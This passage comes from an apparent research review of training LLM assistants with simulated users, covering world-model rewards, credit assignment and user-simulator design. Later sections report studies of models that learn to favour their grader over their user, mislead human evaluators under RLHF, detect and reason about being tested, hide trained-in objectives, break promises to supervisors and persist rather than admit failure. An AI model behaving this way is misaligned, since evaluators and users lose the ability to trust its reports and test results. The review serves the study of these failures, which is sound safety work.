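*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), by researchers at Columbia, Microsoft Research and Dartmouth, gets around this by recording what happens after the model's own actions. One of its two test environments is τ²-Bench, in which the model works as a customer-service agent, using software tools while it talks to a customer played by another language model. The next state after an action is either a tool's output or the customer's next message. The researchers divide the recordings into triples of history, action and next state. The model then reasons about a history and an action, writes a prediction ŝ, and gets the reward

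r = 1 if 1 − cos(E(ŝ), E(s)) < τ, and 0 otherwise

Here, s is what happened, E is an off-the-shelf program that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, cos measures how similar two such lists are, and τ is a cutoff. So a prediction counts as right if it means roughly the same as what happened, even if the wording is different.

This reward has a drawback when users differ. Suppose 40% of users would answer the question about the date. A prediction that the user will answer earns the reward 40% of the time, and a prediction that the user won't earns it 60% of the time, so training pushes the model to predict every time that the user won't answer. If the model acted on that prediction, it would guess the date, which is worth 0.5. Asking would be worth 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. Training on log-probability avoids this mistake. If the model gives an answer the probability p,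 its average score is

0.4 log p + 0.6 log(1 − p)

which is highest when p is 0.4. A transition function consists of probabilities, and a reward for the closest single guess doesn't teach them.

### Whether prediction makes a better assistant

Training on predictions alone raised the average success rate of the customer-service agent, a version of Qwen3-8B, from 31.9% to 38.8%, although the agent received no reward for completing tasks. Reinforcement learning on task success alone raised it to 38.0%, and prediction training followed by task training raised it to 43.7%. A control model trained on the same data, but rewarded only for using the right format, stayed at 32.2%, so the gain came from predicting what happens next rather than from extra practice with the format.

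It's less clear that the improvement came from predicting the customer. The success rates don't separate what the model learned about tools from what it learned about people. One of the clearest changes in its behavior was in tool use, where the share of calls with invented names or wrong arguments fell from 24.9% to 8.8%. In one example, the trained model also considers that airplane mode may be switched on, which the untrained model overlooked. This is knowledge of what may be wrong on the customer's side, but it isn't a prediction of how the customer will respond to being asked.

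A baseline trained to reproduce the next states word for word, without reasoning, scored 27.9% on customer service, no better than the untrained model. Gandhi and colleagues measured the predictions themselves, while *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* measured how well the model worked afterwards, so the two results need not conflict. Imitating raw outputs can damage other abilities that an agent needs. In the other test environment, a text game about household tasks, word-for-word training cut the success rate from 13.0% to 2.8%, and the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by 10 points.

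In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) describe an assistant that uses predictions about its user to decide when to revise its drafts. At each turn, the assistant can ask a question, write a draft or submit the last draft it showed. After writing a draft, it predicts the user's reply. Fixed rules then check the predicted reply for signs of dissatisfaction, such as "wrong" or "could you". If there are any, the assistant revises the draft up to three times before showing it to the user.

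The assistant is again Qwen3-8B, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, plays the user. Training minimizes

L = L_reward + ηλ L_pred

L_reward comes from reinforcement learning on whole conversations, where the reward is task success minus a small penalty for the user's effort. L_pred is the average of −log π(u ∣ h, d), where u is the user's reply, h is the conversation, and d is the draft along with anything the assistant wrote before it in that turn. λ is a fixed weight, and η keeps the prediction term from dominating. Like AssistanceZero, the assistant learns directly from its user's behavior as well as from the reward.

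A user replies only to the draft they see. After the conversation, Zeng and colleagues ask the simulator how it would have replied to each discarded draft. The assistant therefore trains on one user's reactions to several drafts, which no log of real conversations contains.

The table gives the scores, multiplied by 100. They are the share of math problems solved, the share of tests that the submitted code passed, and the overlap between the submitted document and the one the user had in mind.

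| Assistant | Math | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 69.1 | 34.0 | 13.7 |
| Reward training, no drafting loop | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Reward training with the loop | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Reward training with the loop and the prediction loss | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

The full method beat plain reward training by 5.5 points in math, but only 1.8 of those points came from the prediction loss. The other 3.7 came with the loop, which lets the model check its work. In coding, the loop alone brought no improvement and the prediction loss added 4.1 points. Without the penalty for the user's effort, the prediction loss added 5.0 points in math, 6.3 in coding and 1.1 in writing. It helped in all six comparisons, so the effect is probably real. But several of the differences are about as large as the standard errors (about 1.7 points in math, 3 in coding and 0.5 in writing). Each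 model was also evaluated only once, which can't show how much the results would vary if the training were repeated.

The loss clearly improved the predictions. Zeng and colleagues measured the word overlap between predicted and actual replies on a scale from 0 to 100. With the prediction loss, overlap in coding rose from 14.0 to 43.8. Without it, overlap fell slightly, from 13.8 to 12.8, even though the simulated user and the reward were the same. There were smaller gaps in math and writing, and in scores from a language-model judge. Training with a simulated user was therefore not enough to teach the assistant to say what the user would reply, though it may have learned more about the user than it could put into words.

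In coding and writing, the assistants trained with plain reward training, without the loop, ended the conversation after their first program or draft and never used the simulated user's feedback.

The better predictions might come from recognizing errors rather than from understanding people better. In the math task, the simulated user judges whether the solution is right, so the assistant can predict "I think that's wrong" by spotting an error in its own work. The replies come from a larger model with access to reference information, and learning to predict them could teach the assistant to recognize bad solutions without teaching it anything about the person who asked. Zeng and colleagues found that revisions improved math answers more when the assistant had trained on predictions, which is consistent with both explanations. One could test them by replacing the user's replies with impersonal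 error reports of the same content and checking whether the gain remained.

Writing is a better test of understanding, because the user wants a particular document that the request doesn't fully describe. The prediction loss raised the writing score by only about one point, but also reduced the user's replies by 17%.

The assistant uses its predictions only for drafts. It doesn't predict the answer to a question before deciding whether to ask it, so the method doesn't address the choice in the date example. The trained assistant never asked a question in math, and questions made up 2.9% of its actions in coding. When Zeng and colleagues changed the training to keep questions frequent, scores fell in all three tasks. They name a study with human users as the most important next step.

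### Better help without better prediction

An assistant can also learn to use facts about its user without being trained to predict what the user will say. In *Mind2Dialogue*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address the problem that ordinary training data rarely contains replies by someone who knows what the user is thinking. They simulate a user with an explicit mental state, a record of values, goals, mood and current concerns that changes from turn to turn. This record guides both the user's messages and the replies of an "Oracle" assistant that can see it. They then train a second model to reproduce the Oracle's replies from the conversation alone. As in ordinary fine-tuning, the loss excludes the user's turns.

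The training set was small, with 3,312 examples of dialogue and 4,932 questions and answers about simulated users. On a test of whether replies respect preferences from earlier in a conversation, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 23.4% to 56.8%, Llama-3.1-8B gained 40.9 points, and OLMo-3-7B gained 26.6. Wang and colleagues also tested the models on short stories in which a character sees or misses an event, and the model has to work out what the character will believe or do. Qwen and Llama improved, but OLMo lost 8.2 points on beliefs and 7.0 on actions, despite its large gain in following preferences.

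A separate comparison on Llama showed the reverse. Training only on the questions and answers raised its average on the tests of belief and action from 40.5% to 52.3%, but slightly lowered its score for following preferences, from 24.5% to 22.7%. The belief and action tests concern characters in stories, so they only indirectly measure how well a model predicts its own user. Even so, the results show that a developer can't assume that a model that gives better personalized replies has also become better at predicting people.

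The Oracle method also has a weakness that the date example brings out. By Wang and colleagues' analysis, the ideal student gives each reply with the probability

q̄(y ∣ x) = E[q(y ∣ x, s)]

where y is the reply, x is the conversation, and the average is over the mental states s that fit the conversation. An Oracle that can see that the user means March 4 has no reason to ask. If half the users mean March 4 and half mean April 3, the student learns to write each date half the time and never to ask, which is worth 0.5. With users who clarify nine times in ten, asking would have been worth 0.85. The Oracle demonstrates how to use knowledge about a user, but it never needs to show how to obtain it.

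### The same user, two replies

To establish that a chat model has a world model of the conversation, researchers would need to show that it correctly predicts how the same user would react to different replies. Accurately predicting the user's next message in ordinary conversations isn't enough, because much of what people write doesn't depend on the assistant's last reply. A user working through a list of questions will probably ask the fourth after the third, however good the answer was.

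Garg's method suggests a suitable baseline: how well a predictor does when it sees the conversation without the assistant's latest reply. Only the improvement from adding that reply is evidence about the effect of the model's own actions.

The experiment is easy with simulated users, because the simulator can respond to two different replies from the same starting point. Zeng and colleagues already collect such responses for training. But they measured prediction accuracy only on the drafts that the assistant showed, so their results don't establish whether the assistant can predict which of two drafts would satisfy the user.

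A person can't react to two replies from the same state of mind, because reading the first changes it. Developers could instead randomly assign different replies to different people. Suppose 1,000 people send an ambiguous request, and the assistant asks a random half of them one short question and the other half a list of three. If 70% of the first group answer and 40% of the second, a chat model with a good world model should have predicted roughly those rates. A model that predicted 55% for both groups would match the overall rate exactly but miss the effect of the wording.

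This experiment tests whether the model can predict how users behave in general. To test whether it can predict how a particular person behaves, researchers would have it predict which users would answer the short question but ignore the list, and then check whether the difference between the two wordings was larger among those users than among the rest.

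## Does training teach a model about its user or about its grader?

In reward training, a model's score depends on the grader as well as the conversation. A capable model might therefore get better at predicting what the grader will reward without learning anything about how its user will react. Something like this happened on a small scale to the dialogue models Gandhi and colleagues trained on a judge's scores.

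### When the user and the grader come apart

A user's reaction can affect the reward in two ways. It can change what the model can do next. For example, if the user clarifies a date, the model can put the correct one in an invitation. The reaction can also change the score directly, as when a grader reads the transcript and gives credit if the user seems satisfied. If the reaction does neither, training doesn't favor a model that anticipates what the user will say.

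Suppose a simulated user follows a fixed script and answers every first draft with "Thanks, now make it shorter." The message is the same whatever the draft, so the model can't learn from it which drafts please people. Or suppose the score comes only from hidden tests of a finished program. The user still matters if the model has to ask what the program should do. But if the first message already contains everything the tests check, the model can ignore the user's later reactions.

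When the user's own verdict is the reward, the user is the grader, so predicting one means predicting the other. That arrangement also rewarded assistant B for lowering its user's standards. It is safer to use a grader that checks whether the user got what they wanted, in a task where the model can find out what the user wants only by dealing with them well.

Good behavior in training doesn't reveal what a model has learned. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that does what people intend and a model that does what the grader rewards act identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. The paper, from OpenAI and Apollo Research (which tests AI models for deceptive behavior), calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards.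 This differs from reward hacking, since a coding model with a fixed habit of skipping difficult tests hacks its reward but may not represent a grader at all.

### Environments with nobody to return to

*Simulated Users & Sad AIs*, a July 2026 essay on LessWrong, attributes part of the reward hacking in current models to how training environments handle the user. It begins with faulty grading, which is already an accepted cause. OpenAI audited a well-known set of programming tasks and found that 18.8% of those it examined had tests for features the problem description never mentioned. A model trained on such tasks would do better by finding out what the tests check than by reading the request. Developers have been removing such faults, but reward hacking continues.

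The essay's next example is a model that has run out of legitimate ideas on a coding problem. It could tell the user it is stuck, or keep going and try something illegitimate. In a training environment with no user, saying it is stuck is never rewarded, while persisting occasionally is, so after enough training the model learns never to stop.

Developers can add tasks that reward giving up, such as asking the model to repair a file that doesn't exist, but the problem in those tasks usually appears early. If training never includes a task that proves impossible only after ten million tokens of work, the model can learn to admit failure on short jobs and never on long ones. The author adds that this training would make even a model that at first admitted failure on both less likely to admit it on long ones.

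Adding such tasks may not help if the model can tell them apart from the others. Suppose 20% of the tasks are impossible, and on these an honest report gets a reward of 1 and continuing gets 0. On the other 80%, a report gets 0, and continuing succeeds one time in twenty, for a reward of 1. Always reporting averages 0.2 and always continuing averages 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, so a model that couldn't tell the two kinds of task apart would learn to report. A model that can tell them apart averages 0.24 by reporting on the impossible tasks and continuing on the rest. Training therefore reinforces the use of any clue that separates them, such as how long the model has been working, even if a real user would want an honest report in both.

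The essay extends the argument to everything an engineer might bring back to a manager, such as a warning that the request is a bad idea, a list of questions, or finished work with one small change. Many contractors and companies build training environments, and they may disagree about which of these to reward. If they do, no general way of dealing with users scores consistently well. A model does best by recognizing whose environment it is in and following that environment's rule, or by continuing with the task when it can't. The essay compares this to RLHF, where raters who disagree may teach a model to give vague answers that most of them will accept.

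The author admits having "no direct evidence" that simulated users are sloppy or inconsistent, and infers it from the number of vendors. The author offers one supporting observation, that some people constantly complain about models cheating on their work while others hardly ever see it. This would make sense if their work resembled different training environments, but also if some people set harder tasks or checked the results more carefully. The author thinks four to ten people with an unbiased sample of a tenth or a fifth of the environments could find the cause of the misbehavior in a month or two.

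The essay also proposes a cause of cheating that doesn't involve a flawed grader. It cites an experiment in which a model solved Python problems under instructions that allowed it to write special cases for faulty tests. The researchers removed every solution with special cases, then trained a model on the rest without those instructions. The trained model cheated far more than before, apparently because the remaining solutions contained traces of the same way of thinking. So a model that cheats hasn't necessarily learned what its grader will accept.

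### What a grader that can't see the answer teaches

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (ICLR 2025) is often the first evidence people mention for the claim that models learn their graders. In its experiments on programming and questions about long stories, RLHF made the models better at convincing human evaluators but no better at the tasks.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a 2026 ICLR blog post, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined that paper's code. In the story task, the software cut each story off so early that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model received the question, the possible answers and the trained model's argument, but none of the story. Because the trained model couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't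 check it, training could reward only plausible arguments. In their own run of the original set-up, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

They then gave both sides the full story, switched to a newer model that could read it, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. The grader's score also rose, so the model earned its reward by getting better at the task.

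Chandna and colleagues conclude that the missing text entirely explains the reward hacking in the original simulation, but their results don't quite support this. When they cut the text again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose, so the change of model or the added reasoning must have made some difference. They also reran only one of the settings and didn't repeat the study with human evaluators. The original team replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real evaluators don't see everything either.

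The critique is consistent with the claim that training on human feedback can reward misleading people, but it weakens the evidence that ordinary RLHF does so to the extent reported. It also suggests that the problem should be expected when the model can't find the right answer and the grader can't check it, because learning about the grader then helps the model most. A chat model that gives medical or legal advice to a rater without the relevant expertise may be close to that situation.

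In a 2025 experiment on hidden objectives, Anthropic trained a model on documents describing what reward models prefer, and the model began to act on those preferences. Anthropic also trained it to hide this objective, then had four teams of people investigate it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues have since released a version that anyone can examine (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). Because Anthropic gave the model this information and trained it to conceal its objective, the experiment shows only that a model can turn facts about its graders' weaknesses into a general way of behaving, not that it would discover such facts in ordinary training.

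### Awareness of evaluation during training

Evidence from ordinary training comes mainly from what models write in their reasoning. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI described a stretch of reinforcement learning that went into o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. It was meant to improve capabilities and included no alignment tasks, which test whether a model misbehaves when it has an incentive to. Yet when the researchers gave successive versions of the model such tests, the share of responses in which it wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

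OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) adds that this figure stayed at zero on tests of capability. A broader category, which Schoen and Nitishinskaya call metagaming, rose on both kinds of test. It covers any reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story the model has been given, such as what hidden tests might check. Metagaming increased even on tasks where the model's reasoning didn't get longer, so it wasn't just a result of thinking more. The model also searched its environment for a grader more often. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that some agents it had investigated seemed to be motivated mainly by an interest in how a scorer worked.

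The effects of safety training varied by task. On a task that tempts the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misbehavior from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model acquired better motives or stopped writing down its reasoning. On an impossible programming task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary chat. In a sample of ChatGPT traffic, reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03% of the model's turns. This is some evidence that chat models don't constantly think about a grader, but the figure includes only what they put into words.

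Measurements of internal activations suggest that grader awareness is more common than a model's written output shows. Citing Anthropic's system cards (the documents that accompany a model's release), Højmark and colleagues report that a monitor found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 in which neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of a grader changed the model's behavior and lowered its reward in training, which suggests that the representation had helped it earn reward. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, activations indicated that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioral tests.

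It is less clear how much this changes what the models do. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model mentions being evaluated significantly more often than earlier models did and seems largely able to tell tests from real use, but that this has had "only modest behavioral effects" so far. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness in that model. More broadly, it argues that monitoring written reasoning misses whatever a model leaves out, and that the evaluator models come largely from the same family as the model they evaluate and may share its assumptions.

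The ability to tell a user from an evaluator doesn't seem to come from reward training. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built a probe from 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, one prompt began "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They used the probe to separate real chats from questions in an honesty test. In each of six open models, the probe at the best layer ranked a random real chat above a random test question more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the two Olmo models, whose developers publish every training stage, the probe could already separate the two after pretraining, did so better after supervised fine-tuning, and then stayed about the same.

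The models rarely mentioned it. In the larger Olmo model, the share of answers with any sign of awareness rose from 0.9% after pretraining to 3.4% after fine-tuning and 6.1% after training to reason. Together with the o3 results, this suggests that a model learns the distinction mostly from text, and that later training makes it more likely to reason about it.

Garg's objection to the user probes applies here too, since test questions and real chats differ in style. Heidari and colleagues compared their probe with random directions in the model's activations, but this doesn't rule out an effect of style. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) shows that style can strongly affect models' judgments of whether a transcript comes from an evaluation. Adding a GPT model's first reply to the user's message raised the judged probability of an evaluation by 0.31, compared with 0.09 for a Claude model's reply. So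 part of what looks like suspicion of the user is a response to how an assistant wrote.

A critic in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a LessWrong discussion, objects to treating a model's inferences about whether it is being graded as a peculiar form of scheming, because any capable model has to consider what process produced the text in front of it. This is a fair point, especially for conversation, where a model that works out that it is talking to a scripted evaluator has understood its interlocutor correctly. But this awareness alone doesn't determine whether the model then serves the user or the grader.

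### Setting the grader against the user

Researchers can test whether a model follows its user or its grader by holding the request fixed, separately changing what the model knows about the user and about the scoring, and seeing which change alters the reply. The simplest way is to put both kinds of information in the prompt. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicates that a grader rewards even ones. A version of o3 from late in its capabilities training answered 4. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* uses the same kind of conflict. The model followed the hint over the user's instruction more often as capabilities training went on, while the released version of o3 followed it less.

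Hints in a prompt are hard to interpret, however, because a capable model may recognize the test. In one transcript, a model's reply looked loyal to the user, but the model had reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that.

Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the model believed before the test began. They trained it on thousands of invented news articles, memos and papers describing what different parties prefer. None of the documents showed an AI model acting on those preferences, since it could simply have copied the behavior. For a neutral habit of programming style, f, they made two copies of a model. One learned that the grader G prefers f and users U prefer the opposite, and the other learned the reverse. The measure is

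gap = R(G prefers f, U prefers not-f) − R(G prefers not-f, U prefers f)

where R is the share of programs written in style f. If the first copy uses f in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favor. A model that follows users gets a negative gap. The two parties have to disagree because a model that learned only about the grader's taste might reasonably assume that users share it. Earlier attempts had failed for this reason.

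The team checked the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one copy to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified all three correctly. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the copy trained to please users slightly favoring the grader. The team thinks this copy had learned its role least well, from a base model that already leaned toward the grader. The result is still a reason to be cautious about small gaps between grader and user.

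Across four versions of o3 from the same capabilities training, the average gap in the grader's favor grew, whether the grader was paired against users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. Training therefore made the model more responsive to the grader in particular, rather than to authorities in general.

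The effect was larger in models that Redwood Research had trained in environments where they learned to cheat on tests. On short Python tasks, the gap between grader and users grew from 29 to 83 points in gpt-oss-120b, but only from 0 to 7 in Kimi K2.5.

The same method also worked in a test of honesty, where a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish its task only by using it. The late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and 9% of the time if it had learned the reverse. An early version did so 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

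This is good evidence that reward training can shift a model toward its grader, though it comes from a single training run of one model family, before any safety training, and mostly from short programming tasks. It is weaker evidence about whether a model learns its user. The documents described users as a worldwide community of programmers with settled tastes, so the model didn't need to predict how the person in the conversation would react. A model could predict that reaction very well and still favor what the grader wants.

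A chat version could use the ambiguous date. Researchers would train one copy of a model on documents in which raters prefer clarifying questions, and another on documents in which raters prefer finished drafts. They would then give each copy the request "Draft an invitation for 03/04" at the end of two kinds of conversation, one in which the user has answered all the model's earlier questions and one in which the user has ignored them all. The table gives invented percentages of replies that include a question about the date.

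| User's history | What raters prefer | A model that follows its user | A model that follows its grader | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions | Questions | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| Answers questions | Drafts | 90 | 10 | 50 |
| Ignores questions | Questions | 10 | 90 | 60 |
| Ignores questions | Drafts | 10 | 10 | 30 |

Only the two middle rows separate the first two models. Ordinary training data can't separate them because raters mostly reward what users want. For the mixture, the rate moves by 20 points on average when the user's history changes, and by 30 when the raters' preference changes.

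Those two numbers don't directly show which influence is stronger, because a few ignored questions may be weaker evidence than thousands of documents. Comparing the same model before and after training avoids this problem, since the cues stay the same. Researchers could train two copies of one model with the same grader, one with users who respond to its replies and the other with users who follow a fixed script. If the user's history then influenced the first copy more than the second, the responsive users would have taught the model something that the grader alone did not.

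## How simulated users are built and trained against

During training, developers have the assistant talk with a second model that plays the user and responds to it. They normally update only the assistant and keep the user model fixed.

### One pass through the training loop

Each conversation starts from a hidden intent, c, such as "get an invitation written for April 3". The simulator receives the intent and the assistant doesn't. The simulator opens with a message, perhaps "Draft an invitation for 03/04", and the two models take turns. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, write one exchange as

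yₜ ~ π(· ∣ Hₜ)

xₜ₊₁ ~ u(· ∣ c, Hₜ, yₜ)

where Hₜ is the conversation so far, yₜ is the assistant's reply, and xₜ₊₁ is the user's next message. The sign ~ means that a model draws its text at random from its own probabilities. The assistant is π and the simulator is u, so the second line is the transition function of this environment. The exchange continues until the task's stopping condition or a limit on turns, and a grader then scores the whole conversation.

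In training with GRPO, the assistant attempts the same task several times, and each conversation's credit, before scaling, is its score minus the group's mean. Suppose there are four conversations. In two of them the assistant guesses the date, once rightly and once wrongly, and scores 1 and 0. In the other two it asks, the simulated user clarifies, and each conversation scores 0.9 after a penalty of 0.1 for asking. The mean is 0.7, so the guesses receive credits of +0.3 and −0.7 and the questions receive +0.2 each, which shifts the assistant toward asking. If the simulated user had instead replied "just do it" both times, and the assistant had then guessed rightly once and wrongly once, the conversations with questions would have scored 0.9 and −0.1. The mean would have been 0.45 and the credits for asking would have added up to −0.1, so training would have shifted the assistant away from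 asking.

The loss covers only the assistant's words, as in ordinary fine-tuning, so training never directly corrects the assistant's wrong predictions about what the user will say.

The loop also needs many user messages. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, estimate about 4 million for one training run: 2,000 tasks, 15 passes through them, 8 conversations per task and up to 16 turns in each. They could not afford GPT-4o at that scale for their main experiments, so they used an open model, Qwen3-32B, to simulate the user in training and GPT-4o in the final tests.

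### Dividing the credit among turns

A score for the whole conversation doesn't identify the reply that earned it. One remedy, known as reward-to-go, credits each turn with the rewards that follow it, discounted by their distance:

r̃ₜ = Σⱼ₌ₜᵀ γ^(j−t) rⱼ

Suppose a conversation's three turns earn rewards of 0, 0 and 1. With a discount factor γ of 0.8, their discounted returns are 0.64, 0.8 and 1, so a clarifying question on the first turn gets credit for the correct draft on the third. When Qian and colleagues gave each turn only its own reward, most turns received zero and training soon collapsed.

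Reward-to-go gives the most credit to the turns closest to success, whether or not they contributed most. If the first turn was the decisive question and the second was a pleasantry, the pleasantry gets more credit (0.8 against 0.64).

*CollabLLM* (2025) estimates a reply's worth by simulating the conversation onward from it. In outline, the developers pause after a reply y, let the two models finish the conversation K times, and average the results:

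V(H, y) ≈ (1/K) Σₖ R(τₖ)

where τₖ is the k-th finished conversation and R is its score. For the ambiguous date, with simulated users who clarify nine times in ten, conversations continued from the question would average about 0.85 and those continued from a guess about 0.5. A pleasantry would leave the average roughly where it was, so it would earn nothing. Each reply now requires several extra conversations, and if the simulator is wrong about how users react, the error goes straight into the reply's estimated worth. Scoring a step by its simulated outcome also gives up the protection that MONA offers against steering, as the loan experiment showed.

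Qian and colleagues compared simpler schemes. They varied how each turn was credited separately from how the whole conversation was scored. GRPO uses the conversation score to compare conversations. The score was either the plain sum of the rewards or a discounted sum, Σⱼ γ^(j−1) rⱼ, which is lower when success comes late. In the discounted sum, a success on turn 3 counts 0.64 and one on turn 10 counts 0.13, while both count 1 in the plain sum. The table gives average test scores for two sizes of Qwen3 model.

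| Credit for each turn | Score of the conversation | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Discounted sum | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Reward-to-go | Discounted sum | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Own reward, rescaled to between 0.5 and 1 | Discounted sum | 0.515 | 0.534 |
| Equal | Plain sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |

The best results came from giving every turn in a conversation the same credit and discounting only the total reward. Favoring early success helped more than any attempt to single out the useful turns.

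The discount also contains an assumption about users' patience. If a question delays the draft by one turn and carries no other penalty, asking about the date is worth 0.8 × (0.5 + 0.5q), where q is the share of users who clarify. This exceeds the 0.5 for guessing only if q is above 0.25. With no discount, asking would be worth more than guessing if any users clarified. The developers chose 0.8, so how often the trained assistant asks depends on their choice as well as the simulated users' behavior.

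### Eight environments and their rewards

*UserRL* provides eight environments, called gyms. The assistant has at most three kinds of move: speaking to the user, searching, and submitting an answer.

| Environment | The assistant's task | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|
| IntentionGym | find what is missing from a vague request | questions that address the missing details |
| TravelGym | book a trip that fits unstated preferences | asking about a preference (0.2), a valid search (0.2), the best option (1) or an acceptable one (0.8) |
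| PersuadeGym | argue the user out of an opinion | each step the user moves toward disagreement |
| TurtleGym | uncover the hidden twist in a story | a better explanation than the last one |
| TelepathyGym | guess what the user is thinking of | the right guess |
| FunctionGym | find the rule behind the user's answers about numbers | the right answer to a test case |
| TauGym | serve a customer with software tools | completing the request |
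| SearchGym | answer a question with web searches | the right answer |

These environments differ in how much the user matters. FunctionGym's user is a calculator that applies a fixed rule, and SearchGym's is mostly a search engine. In IntentionGym, one model call writes the user's answer and another compares the question with a list of the missing details, so the reward for a question doesn't depend on the answer. TravelGym similarly gives a reward of 0.2 for a suitable question, regardless of what it leads to. This resembles the fixed score for a question in single-turn training, although the assistant still needs the traveler's answers to choose well later.

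Qian and colleagues trained on five of the environments and kept IntentionGym, TelepathyGym and SearchGym for testing. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the models on 1,000 of the best conversations in which GPT-4o had played both sides. Without this fine-tuning, the models improved for a while and then stalled at a lower level.

The trained 8B model averaged 0.565, compared with 0.470 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 0.445 for GPT-4o and 0.313 for an untrained Qwen3 model four times its size. But 471 of the 1,010 test tasks come from TravelGym, which accounts for about four-fifths of the lead over GPT-4o. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored higher than the trained model in the story game, the guessing game and web search. The result is good evidence that training helps with this kind of task, but weaker evidence that it teaches a general skill in dealing with users.

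In a further test, five doctoral students in computer science replaced the simulated user in the two guessing games. The 8B model scored 0.56 in TelepathyGym with GPT-4o and 0.78 with the students. GPT-4o mostly answered yes, no or maybe, as instructed, while the students gave hints, such as saying that an event was in the past "but not that far". The higher score may be due more to easier games than to anything the model had learned about people. The test included only trained models, so it can't separate the two explanations.

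### Simulators made from prompts and from real chats

The simulated users in *UserRL* are assistant models that developers have only prompted to act as users. Such role-played simulators tend to know too much and cooperate too readily. Phan and colleagues measured one effect of this by having a GPT-5.5 agent do the customer-service tasks of τ-bench, the source of TauGym, with both real and simulated customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with real people, but in 82.4% to 84.4% when a leading commercial model played the customer. With two small off-the-shelf models, its success rate was about 15 points lower than with people. Simulators trained for the role came closer, within 10.3 points of the rate with people.

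The first widely noticed simulator of this trained kind is UserLM, which *Flipping the Dialogue* introduced in October 2025. Its developers took 343,951 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chats with ChatGPT, and had GPT-4o summarize what each user was trying to do. They then trained a model to write the user's side. For user turns uₜ and assistant turns aₜ, the loss is

L = −Σₜ log p(uₜ ∣ c, u₁, a₁, …, uₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

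This reverses the usual masking, so the user's words are the targets and the assistant's words are only input. After the assistant's last reply, the target is a special marker that ends the conversation, so the model also learns when users end a conversation.

The summary of the user's intent given to the simulator has to be vague. In early trials, a simulator with a full description repeated it, and one with no description was impossible to direct toward a task. UserLM predicted people's messages better when its developers started from a base model than from one already trained as an assistant.

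Two of the tests show that a model trained as an assistant often keeps acting like one when it plays a user. In one, the simulated user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, stayed in its role only 39% of the time and otherwise tried to answer its own question. The 8-billion-parameter version of UserLM stayed in its role 94% of the time. In the other test, the simulators had to recognize when a real conversation had ended. On a 100-point scale that penalizes both missed endings and false alarms, GPT-4o scored 1 and UserLM scored 64.

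GPT-4o solved 74.6% of a set of math and programming problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but only 57.4% when UserLM did. UserLM's developers consider the lower figure more realistic, and the customer-service results of Phan and colleagues also suggest that the higher one is inflated. But some of the drop may come from the simulator's own mistakes. UserLM revealed about 76% of the information in the task, compared with about 85% for GPT-4o as the user. It was also far more likely to add its own demands, such as a name for the function or a ban on certain built-in commands. Without data from people working on the same problems, it is impossible to tell how much of the 17-point drop comes from these mistakes and how much from the assistant coping badly with ordinary users.

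### Rewards for passing as a person

A simulator trained only to imitate chats tends to drift off its task or end the conversation early. Reinforcement learning can correct this, but developers then need a reward for behaving like a real user, and simulators, like assistants, learn to score well on such rewards without behaving as intended.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, reward a simulator for being hard to tell apart from a particular person. Their method, Turing-RL, gives a large judge model the person's earlier messages and two candidates for the next one. The person wrote one of these and the simulator, based on Qwen3-8B, wrote the other. The judge returns a score s from 1 (the person's message is clearly the real one) to 7 (the simulator's is), and the reward is

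r = (min(s, 5) − 1) / 6

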